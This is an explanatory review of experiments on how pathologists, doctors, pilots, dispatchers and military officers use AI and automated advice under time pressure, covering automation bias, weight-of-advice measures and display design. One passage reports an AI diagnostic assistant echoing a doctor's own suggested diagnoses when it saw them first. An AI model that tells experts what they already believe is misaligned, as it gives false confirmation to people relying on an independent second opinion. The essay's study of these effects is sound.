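The 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half the group had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists normally estimate by eye.

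Participants first judged all 20 images alone. After a two-week break they judged the same images with an AI system that detected cells, marked them and gave its own percentage. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

| Average error, in percentage points | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant, but practice may explain some of it because everyone used the AI in the second round. The harm from the time limit is less certain, since it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test of the unaided round.

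Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. They counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the right side of the threshold. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7 percent, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side and a participant who had been correct without AI switched to that side. Nineteen of these reversals happened with the countdown and 19 without it.

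In another 29 cases, correct advice led people to fix a mistake. The AI reduced the average error, but when people crossed the threshold to agree with it, they were wrong slightly more often than right. A laboratory that mainly needs to know whether a sample is good enough to test might gain less from this system than the drop in average error suggests.

The 7 percent is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk of a reversal when an expert is right and the AI is wrong must be higher. But nobody judged the images a second time without AI, and some people would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look anyway.

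### How far people move towards advice

The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

*w* = (final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose 35 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 32 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 12 percent, and settles on 22 percent. The weight on the AI's estimate is (22 − 32) / (12 − 32) = 0.5. This is a reversal, because the first estimate was on the correct side of the 25 percent threshold and the final one is not. With a weight of 0.3, the final estimate would have been 26 percent, which is still on the correct side.

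The weight people give to advice is measured from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners in a study of AI estimates of cancer risk gave those estimates a weight of about 0.54.

In the pathology experiment, reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a significant difference. Reliance can increase in this way without causing more reversals. In the example, the pathologist would answer 22.4 at a weight of 0.48 and 21.2 at a weight of 0.54. Both answers are on the wrong side, but the second is further from the truth.

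The reversals seemed worse with the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points against 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 reversals in each group, and their errors varied widely. By a rough calculation that treats the cases as independent, a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

The reliance figures also need caution because they come from a modified formula that ignores direction. It divides the size of a person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. Someone who goes from 40 to 46 when the AI's advice is 20 has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.19. Since hurried estimates are probably more erratic, the countdown could raise this score without making the AI more persuasive.

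A second analysis estimated how much the final answer depended on the person's first estimate and on the AI's figure. With the countdown, the AI's share rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the first estimate's share fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis avoids the problem of direction, but a more erratic first estimate would also predict the final answer less well. The analysis would then attribute some of that estimate's share to the AI's figure, because it also tracks the truth. The increase in reliance is therefore plausible, but less certain than its *p*-value of 0.017 suggests.

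Participants with more experience relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, from under five years to over 15. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion analysis of the experiment, reports that participants were about as confident with the countdown (3.63 out of 5 on average) as without it (3.65).

### When relying more is sensible

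Moving closer to the AI under time pressure is not necessarily a bias. If the errors of the expert and the AI are independent and neither leans in one direction, the best weight for the advice is

*w* = *e*² / (*e*² + *a*²),

where *e* is the typical size of the expert's error and *a* is the typical size of the AI's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If haste makes the expert less accurate and leaves the AI unaffected, the best weight rises.

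The participants' typical unaided error was 13.55 points without the countdown and 15.29 with it. If the AI's typical error were 14 points, the best weight to give its advice would be 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. These weights match the measured reliance exactly, but only by coincidence, because the 14 is made up. Still, an increase in reliance of about this size could be quite rational.

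The same weight on the AI's advice doesn't suit every image, because the AI was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. Participants gave its poor predictions less weight than its good ones, but the poor ones still influenced their estimates. An expert with time to count a few cells might find out whether a prediction is accurate, but that is much harder in ten seconds.

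### Why experiments disagree about haste

Other experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer of the system's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

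But in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure did not make people rely more on an automated aid. The aid was right only 85 percent of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to rely on it. Earlier studies that found more reliance under time pressure also set much tighter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to use the aid.

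Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* that a time limit can even reduce reliance on AI. They separately varied how long people had to form a first answer and how long they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. People with less time to weigh the suggestion followed the AI less and tended to keep their own answer. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task.

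*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) limited participants' time only in the first phase. The 129 participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they belonged to the same person. The faces then disappeared, and participants saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time. They could take as long as they liked to give a final answer, but they could not look at the faces again to check the system's verdict.

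Participants changed their answer in 17.7 percent of the two-second trials and 14.8 percent of the ten-second ones. Most of this difference may reflect less accurate first answers. The reported averages imply that accuracy before the advice was about 63 percent after two seconds and 68 percent after ten, so hurried participants disagreed with a highly accurate system more often. They did not accept significantly more of its mistakes, but the system made only two at each time limit, too few to rule out a real increase.

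When people can check the AI's advice, it also matters when they see it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 people logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, and others had to answer first. When people saw the recommendation from the start, time pressure significantly increased how often they accepted wrong or second-best suggestions. Under pressure, they accepted more of these than people who had to answer first, but they were faster and about as accurate overall.

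These results mostly make sense if people under time pressure do whatever takes the least effort. When advice is already on the screen and an answer is due, the easiest thing is to accept it, but people who have already answered and have only a few seconds to reconsider can more easily keep their answer. In both cases they have too little time to check, so a time limit can increase or reduce reliance on the advice.

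This explanation was developed after the results were known, so it needs to be tested separately. Most of the participants were also not experts. An expert who recognizes a situation within two seconds may have an answer before reading the advice, even when the advice appears at the same time. That might be one reason the most experienced pathologists relied on the AI least.

Time pressure can also make people worse at using advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people without special expertise tried to identify fake reviews with advice from an AI. Under time pressure, those who started out wrong switched to correct advice less often, and those who started out right resisted wrong advice less often. The paper attributes this to stress making participants rely more on the AI, but greater reliance alone should have made them switch to correct advice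 more often. They seem instead to have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

### Wrong advice without a strict clock

Experts can follow wrong advice even when they have minutes to think. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

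Doctors given accurate AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes one of the planted errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical muscle test whose results the doctors had never been given.

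The average of 73.3 percent includes three cases with accurate advice. If the cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well when the advice was accurate, the doctors scored about 62 percent on the cases with flawed advice. By the same calculation, their score for the top diagnosis was also about 62 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the group with accurate advice. So doctors rejected many of the errors, or never read them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

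In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Compared with working unaided, the clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with predictions and explanations from a standard AI model, but 11.3 points less accurate with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Explanations did not prevent this harm.

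By a rough calculation from these figures, an AI system would have no overall benefit if it behaved like the biased model for more than about 28 percent of patients and like the standard model for the rest. Such biases often affect a particular group, so a hospital could see an overall benefit even while doctors diagnosed that group less accurately than they would have without AI.

### When experts ignore good advice

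Experts can lose a lot by ignoring correct advice, although wrong advice attracts more attention. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could consult a language model scored 76 percent and those with only their usual resources scored 74 percent, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

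The doctors may have asked the model poor questions, ignored good answers or both. The model working alone was given a complete written case, for which someone had already decided what to ask the patient and what to examine, so its advantage would probably be smaller at the bedside.

Hua's figures show more clearly how much accuracy people lose by neglecting the system's advice. Participants' final answers were 78.9 percent accurate, well below the system's 92.3 percent. They made about 2,120 final errors, but the system was wrong in only 774 trials. So in at least six in ten of their errors, the system was right and their final answer differed from it.

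Experience can make people more likely to reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Without AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. When shown GPT-4 verdicts, which the researchers had arranged to be right 80 percent of the time, the tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than the other group but also rejected more correct ones, and were less accurate overall. Their training seems to have made them confident enough to disagree with the AI but not skilled enough to know when they should, though pathologists may have better reason to trust their own judgment.

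The simplest way for emergency doctors to neglect an AI tool is not to open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a system that combines several language models to advise doctors. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system.

Use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study. Within a shift, each extra hour reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28 percent. If a doctor opens it for two in three patients during the first hour, and the odds keep falling at that rate, seven hours later the doctor will open it for about one in six.

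Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, but the reported figures link use to hours on shift, not to measured tiredness or crowding. Late in a shift, doctors may be finishing work on patients whose problems they already understand. The decline over four weeks could also be due to novelty wearing off. The odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have been choosing when it was worth opening.

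Whether the doctors were right to stop depends on how often the advice would have improved a decision. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but appropriate advice doesn't help if it repeats what the doctor already plans to do. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, which could mean that the system had little to offer or that doctors used it too rarely for any benefit to show.

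### Alerts during emergency calls

Software that issues alerts automatically saves experts the effort of opening it. Blomberg and colleagues tested such a system on live emergency calls in Copenhagen (*JAMA Network Open*, 2021). A machine-learning model analysed each conversation as it happened, and when it detected a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

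The model flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls, and 654 of these turned out to be cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognized 93.1 percent of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they did not. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.15), but by a rough calculation the data are compatible with a gain of almost 7 percentage points.

Dispatchers already recognized most of these arrests, which left little room for improvement. The alerts were also wrong about seven times out of eight. A dispatcher who learns this has good reason to discount them, but will then sometimes discount a correct one. Even with the alert on the screen, dispatchers failed to recognize 22 of the 318 arrests. The model was more sensitive than dispatchers working without alerts but, as in Goh's trial, the AI system's advantage on one measure did not make the people using it significantly better.

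This trial comes closer to real urgency than any of the diagnostic experiments, because dispatchers were handling live calls in which every minute without chest compressions mattered. It also shows why a good system can add little in such work, since experienced dispatchers can recognize most of the cardiac arrests that the system can detect.

### Battle plans in eight seconds

Military AI often generates options instead of judging a single case. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and human teams produced plans for the same battle problems. That September, Major General Robert Claude said the AI had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human operators took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the AI's plans were workable, and some mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that wouldn't suit the weather.

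Someone has to find such mistakes before anyone acts on the plan. If an officer needs a minute to check each plan, producing and checking the ten AI plans takes about ten minutes, compared with 19 for the three human plans. That is still a large saving, but much smaller than the difference in production time alone, which was eight seconds against 16 minutes. An officer who checks one promising plan and stops would save far more, and would be working as Klein's fire commanders did.

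The software did better in a later experiment in the series. The Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans. The first figure covers only the best of several systems, and neither figure measures whether a hurried officer would notice the 3 percent that were bad. If the figures hold outside the exercise, though, a commander who rejected the AI's plans on principle would usually end up with a worse plan.

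In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, planners matched missiles to missions, and the researchers tightened the deadlines towards the end. The planners used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but their approach to the problem did not change significantly. The automation reduced their work, so using it more was the easy response.

Salatino and colleagues gave 36 Belgian military cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with or without an AI recommendation. Some scenarios required weighing enemy targets against the risk to civilians. The only significant effect they report on the number of attacks came from the type of scenario.

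Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice, with ratings averaging 69 with AI and 75 without it on a scale from −100 to 100. The four-second limit also lowered the ratings, from 73 to 71, and the drop was larger in scenarios with a moral conflict. Salatino and colleagues connect this lower sense of responsibility with excessive reliance on AI, but they did not report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. People may also feel less responsible for a decision because they had only four seconds to make it.

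### Do newer systems change the result?

These studies used very different kinds of AI, and in several of them the researchers controlled the mistakes.

| Study | AI system | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | A cell detector, trained on images of breast cancer, with its own natural errors | Ten seconds or no limit |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A diagnostic model, in a standard and a deliberately biased version | No strict limit |
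| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, with planted errors | 75 minutes for six cases |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 60 minutes for up to six cases |
| *AI Knows Best* | GPT-4, with the share of correct verdicts fixed | No strict limit |
| The trial reported by Yesil | SHAKED, built on several language models | Real shifts |
| Blomberg and colleagues | A machine-learning model that analysed speech | Live calls |

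The strongest language models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 or ChatGPT-4o, so they should give wrong advice less often. In Qazi's data, doctors chose the right diagnosis about 90 percent of the time with accurate advice and about 62 percent with flawed advice. If those rates stayed the same, cutting the share of flawed advice from 20 to 5 percent would raise overall accuracy from about 85 to about 89 percent.

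The rates might change with a more reliable model, because doctors may check it less often and its errors may be harder to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that fluent, assured language could strengthen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Qazi and Jabbour planted the errors themselves, so their results mainly show how clinicians respond to a wrong answer. Those results would remain relevant with a better model, though wrong answers would be less common.

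Ignoring an AI system's advice also does more harm as the system improves. A doctor loses little by ignoring a system that is only slightly more accurate than they are. The doctors in Goh's study already gave up most of a 16-point advantage with GPT-4, and they would lose more with a stronger model if they used it in the same way.

A second opinion from a newer AI model may not be independent. Bihorac describes a trial at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 doctors worked through written cases. Scores averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when the doctor did, but the difference was not significant. When the AI had seen the doctor's three suggested diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48 percent of the exchanges the researchers examined. When the AI went first, the two lists overlapped completely in only 3 percent. A hurried doctor may therefore mistake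 an AI's repetition of their own diagnoses for independent confirmation.

The way people receive advice is also changing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that makes suggestions by voice while the doctor is still questioning the patient. Doctors don't have to open the system, which should reduce the kind of neglect seen with SHAKED. But its suggestions arrive before the doctor has settled on an answer. In Swaroop's puzzles, time pressure increased over-reliance when advice came first, and the copilot study also found signs of over-reliance. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, from the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup, is a registered randomized trial of advice from ChatGPT-5 for critically ill patients.

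## What form of advice does the least harm when it is wrong?

Designers can't prevent every mistake an aid makes, but they can choose whether it describes the problem or recommends an action, when it gives advice, and what it shows alongside that advice. An experiment on pilots flying in icing conditions shows how much these choices can matter.

Ice can make an aircraft stall by disrupting the airflow over the wings or the tail, and the two stalls need nearly opposite responses. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power after a wing stall, but pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps after a tail stall. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed 386 regional airline pilots while developing an icing warning system, and 93 percent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. However, pilots can't always see the tail.

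For the same project, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 simulated landing approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail, and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do. The displays were right 70 percent of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so pilots had some evidence of their own.

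Both displays helped when they were right and made performance worse than no aid when they were wrong. Pilots stalled 30 percent of the time without an aid, 18 percent when the aid was accurate, and 89 percent when it was inaccurate. These figures combine the two displays. Wrong information did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar, and it did more harm on the command display. This is probably because a pilot who reads "pull up" can act without thinking about the ice, while one who reads "tail ice" still has to work out a response and may notice in the process that the shaking doesn't fit.

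### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Suppose an expert is right with probability *a* when working alone, *r* when the aid is right, and *w* when the aid is wrong. If the aid is right with probability *p*, the expert's overall accuracy with it is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

The aid improves accuracy if this is greater than *a*, which happens when

*p* > (*a* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

In the icing experiment, if avoiding a stall counts as being right, *a* is 0.70, *r* is 0.82 and *w* is 0.11, so the aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to break even. It was right 70 percent of the time. At that rate, pilots with the aid would stall on about 39 percent of approaches, compared with 30 percent without one.

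We can't tell from the combined figures which display has the lower break-even point, the reliability at which an expert does as well with the display as without it. In an invented example, an expert working alone is right 70 percent of the time. With a status display, the expert is right 80 percent of the time when the display is right and 55 percent when it is wrong. With a command display, those figures are 90 and 20 percent. The status display breaks even at 60 percent reliability and the command display at about 71 percent. Above about 78 percent, the command display is better than the status display.

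This treats all errors as equally harmful. But an aid may fail mostly in unusual and dangerous cases, or its wrong advice may lead the expert to do the opposite of what is needed. If an error does *k* times as much harm in the cases the aid gets wrong, the condition becomes

*p* > *k*(*a* − *w*) / [*k*(*a* − *w*) + (*r* − *a*)].

| Invented example | All errors equally harmful | Errors five times as harmful when the aid is wrong |
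|---|---|---|
| Status display is better than no aid | Above 60% | Above 88% |
| Command display is better than no aid | Above 71% | Above 93% |
| Command display is better than status display | Above 78% | Above 95% |

The formula also assumes that people won't change how they use the aid as it improves, but they may. Suppose a manufacturer raises the status display's reliability from 70 to 78 percent, and users respond by checking it less, so that their accuracy when the display is wrong falls from 55 to 30 percent. Their overall accuracy would fall from 72.5 to 69 percent, slightly worse than with no aid. A manufacturer therefore can't use an old break-even figure to approve a new version, because *w* may have changed and has to be measured again.

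### When seconds count

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard seems too strict. In the invented example, a command display that is right 98 percent of the time beats a status display even when its errors are five times as harmful.

Bragg and colleagues draw a more flexible conclusion from the same experiment. They suggest a command display when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But a stall close to the ground is both urgent and severe, so the two parts of this advice conflict when a pilot most needs it.

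The formula is useful because time pressure changes its inputs. Suppose the expert in the example now has three seconds and, without an aid, is right only 40 percent of the time. A status display helps less than before because there is little time to turn a description into an action. With it, the expert is right 55 percent of the time when the display is right and 35 percent when it is wrong. With the command display, those figures are 85 and 15 percent. These numbers are also invented. The command display is now the better choice above 40 percent reliability, or above 77 percent if errors are five times as harmful when the aid is wrong. With more time, those thresholds were 78 and 95 percent.

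The case for a command display depends on how badly the expert would do without one in the time available. It is strong for a surprised pilot who doesn't recognize a stall, but weak for a fire commander who would recognize the right action anyway.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Choosing between status and command displays is part of deciding how much of the work to automate. Researchers call automation higher in degree when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation, or does more of the work within a stage. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation.

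Higher degrees of automation went with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments that compared machines that only helped people understand the situation with machines that also helped them choose the action.

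The −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, judging by the individual results, so it is weaker evidence for status displays than its size suggests. Breakdowns also differ from wrong advice, because people usually know when their automation has stopped but may not know when a command on the screen is wrong. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, which was more weakly linked to the degree of automation (−0.29). Most of the experiments also used students as participants.

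Jamieson and Skraaning accept the selection of the 18 experiments as reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. That is a good reason not to apply the correlations to a particular cockpit or control room, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the effect, which also appeared in the icing experiment with commercial pilots.

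### Answering before seeing the advice

One way to discourage experts from following advice blindly is to withhold it until they have given their own answer. In Swaroop's puzzles, this reduced over-reliance under time pressure but took longer.

People who answer before seeing advice can still abandon a correct answer. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), 50 people each judged 15 cases before and after seeing a prediction from an AI system that was right about 12 of them. Their first answers were right only 53 percent of the time, so they were far from expert. Accuracy rose on all 12 cases the AI got right and fell on all three it got wrong, including two that most participants had first answered correctly.

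*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation were not clearly more accurate than those who saw it immediately, but they came closer to the best possible use of the information they had. Predicting first may therefore help a little without visibly improving accuracy.

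Answering before seeing the aid's advice delays some experts more than others. A fire commander who recognizes a situation at a glance needs only a moment to state an answer. Someone who has to work the problem out must do the whole task before getting any help, which defeats the purpose of the aid when time is short.

### Systems that criticize a plan

A system can also wait for the expert's plan and respond only if it finds a problem. This suits experts who decide by recognition. It should also limit the harm when the system misses a flaw, because the expert carries out the same plan as they would have without the system, unless they treat its silence as approval.

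A critic can also fail by objecting to a good plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it objects to 60 percent of bad plans and 10 percent of good ones. If 80 percent of the expert's plans are good, 60 percent of the objections will be justified, but if 95 percent are good, only 24 percent will be. Better experts therefore have more reason to ignore the critic, much as the Copenhagen dispatchers had reason to discount alerts that were usually wrong.

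An AI critic may also agree with the expert too readily, like the model in the Stanford and Microsoft trial that often repeated the doctor's own diagnoses. The system could guard against this by making its own assessment before it receives the expert's plan, while the expert is still thinking. The expert would still have to tell the system the plan, and a pilot with both hands busy might have no quick way to do so.

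### Explanations and pauses

Explanations can make a recommendation more convincing, even though people often propose them as a way to reduce over-reliance. The assumption is that users who see the reasons for a recommendation can spot bad advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI system's predictions significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the predictions alone. Highly persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them suspicious.

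*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured how often people recovered from an AI system's mistakes on visual puzzles. They recovered from 16.2 percent of the mistakes when they saw explanations written by a language model and 37.5 percent when they saw the system's predicted probabilities. The differences between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), so they only hint that predicted probabilities may be safer than written explanations.

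*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, also from online volunteers. The effect may depend on whether an explanation makes checking the advice easier than redoing the task. A mark on a brain scan makes checking easier because it shows a radiologist where to look, but a fluent paragraph about why someone probably has a high income gives the reader little to check.

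*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial of AI advice with marks on the scans, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 scans. The AI's advice was right 80 percent of the time. Accurate advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84 percent compared with no AI, which would take a reader from 80 percent of scans correct to about 88 percent. Reading time was 1.8 seconds shorter on average, a difference that could be due to chance, so the marks did not seem to slow readers down.

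That comparison covers only accurate advice, so it can't show whether marks protect readers when the AI is wrong. It also doesn't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the advice. In Jabbour's experiment, explanations failed to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model.

The brain scan trial also found that rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than accepting wrong advice did. When an AI system is right four times out of five, users have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Making users more suspicious of all advice could therefore do more harm than the wrong advice they would otherwise accept.

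An enforced pause carries this risk too. Designers might block the "accept" button for several seconds, hoping users will check the advice while they wait. The pause helps only if users have something to check and use the time to check it. Rosbach's pathologists had ten seconds, so an eight-second pause would have left them two. A pause during a stall could be disastrous, given that some pilots who had learned the COOL mnemonic began calling out readings before they had regained control. Pauses make more sense before an irreversible action that can safely wait, such as shutting down an engine that is running badly but not on fire.

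### Showing when the aid is likely to be wrong

Confidence scores have better evidence for urgent work. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, returned to the icing problem with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence.

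Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The second result is particularly useful because an expert who can reverse an action quickly doesn't need to judge the advice perfectly beforehand. However, both groups had the aid, so the experiment doesn't show that pilots did better with it than they would have alone.

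*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that compared several kinds of information about an AI system's reliability. In it, 272 online volunteers judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was correct on 80 percent of the 40 cases.

| What volunteers saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 78.0% |
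| The prediction alone | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the volunteers without AI. The researchers recruited the volunteers without AI separately, so differences between the participants could explain part of the gap. Stating the AI's overall accuracy made people follow it more often but did not significantly improve their answers. This is unsurprising, since knowing that a system is right 80 percent of the time doesn't help anyone identify which of its answers are wrong.

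Showing people an AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases can help them reject a wrong prediction when the figure is low, but it can make them more likely to follow one when the figure is high. Behzad and colleagues chose eight wrong predictions, four with low figures and four with high ones. When the figure was low, the odds that people followed the wrong prediction were 39 percent lower with the confidence score and 45 percent lower with the accuracy figure than with the prediction alone. When it was high, the odds were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy figure.

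Neither figure significantly changed how often people followed the AI across its eight mistakes. The benefit came mainly from people following it more often when it was right. Both figures therefore did more to reduce under-reliance than over-reliance, although a real system whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely might do better on both.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) applies these results to doctors and recommends showing how an AI system has performed on similar cases. It calls this "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident," but the data don't support that. In those cases, volunteers who saw the record followed the wrong prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone. They followed it somewhat less often than volunteers who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant.

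A number takes little time to read, though Behzad and colleagues did not report whether it slowed decisions. In an emergency, the more serious problem may be that there are too few similar past cases to judge by. An AI system that has seen thousands of ordinary chest infections may have seen three cases of a rare poisoning, and a success rate based on three cases is very unreliable.

### Displays built around how experts decide

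All these remedies try to make advice safer, but the US Navy tried starting with the expert. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter. An investigation suggested that stress may have contributed, and the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS.

The programme drew on an approach that Klein (1993) explains to engineers in *Naturalistic Decision Making*. Designers usually know the operator's task, such as protecting an aircraft from threats, but not the difficult decisions within it. Klein recommends interviewing experts to identify these decisions, along with the cues and inferences experts use, then designing the display to support those decisions. For the aircraft, the operator might have to judge whether a friendly interceptor will arrive before the nearest threat.

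*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes studies of how naval officers make decisions. When officers assessed a situation, 87 percent of their information exchanges involved matching events to something they had seen before, and 12 percent involved constructing a story to explain the events. Officers almost always chose an action by recognizing which established tactic applied. In tests with existing equipment, experienced teams confused aircraft with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and held on to early judgments that later information contradicted.

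The researchers designed a set of displays around these strengths and weaknesses:

- **Track profile.** A graph of an aircraft's height and distance over time, with the ranges of its weapons and the ship's. Officers can compare its path with familiar patterns instead of remembering a series of numbers.
- **Response manager.** A timeline of the planned actions for that kind of aircraft, showing when to take each one and which the crew has already taken.
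- **Basis for assessment.** A list of the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, along with the assumptions that each view requires.

The designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, so most of the system works as a status display. The response manager is closer to a command display, but the actions come from orders the officers already know. The list of evidence resembles a critic, because when an officer suspects an attack, it can show which facts don't fit.

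Eight expert teams tested an early version in a simulator. Each team handled two scenarios with the new displays added to its usual equipment and two without them. The scenarios packed many aircraft, some with unclear intentions, into a short time. With the displays, teams identified significantly more of the important aircraft in the early and middle parts of a scenario and were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The teams did not issue more warnings or aim more radar at suspicious aircraft, either of which could provoke an innocent or undecided pilot.

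This is good evidence that hurried experts can benefit from displays that match the way they decide, as Klein's group had predicted from the fireground interviews. The experiment tested all the displays together, so we can't tell which ones helped. The officers might have noticed a false altitude more easily on a graph of the whole flight than in a single number, but Morrison and colleagues report no test with errors planted in the displays.

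A system meant to support the user's decisions can also hinder them. *Decisions, decisions and even more decisions* describes a live field trial of a digital system for planning and managing land warfare. Flaws in the system made decisions harder, slower and more prone to error, and sometimes gave soldiers extra decisions about how to use the system itself.

### Which remedies have experts tested under pressure?

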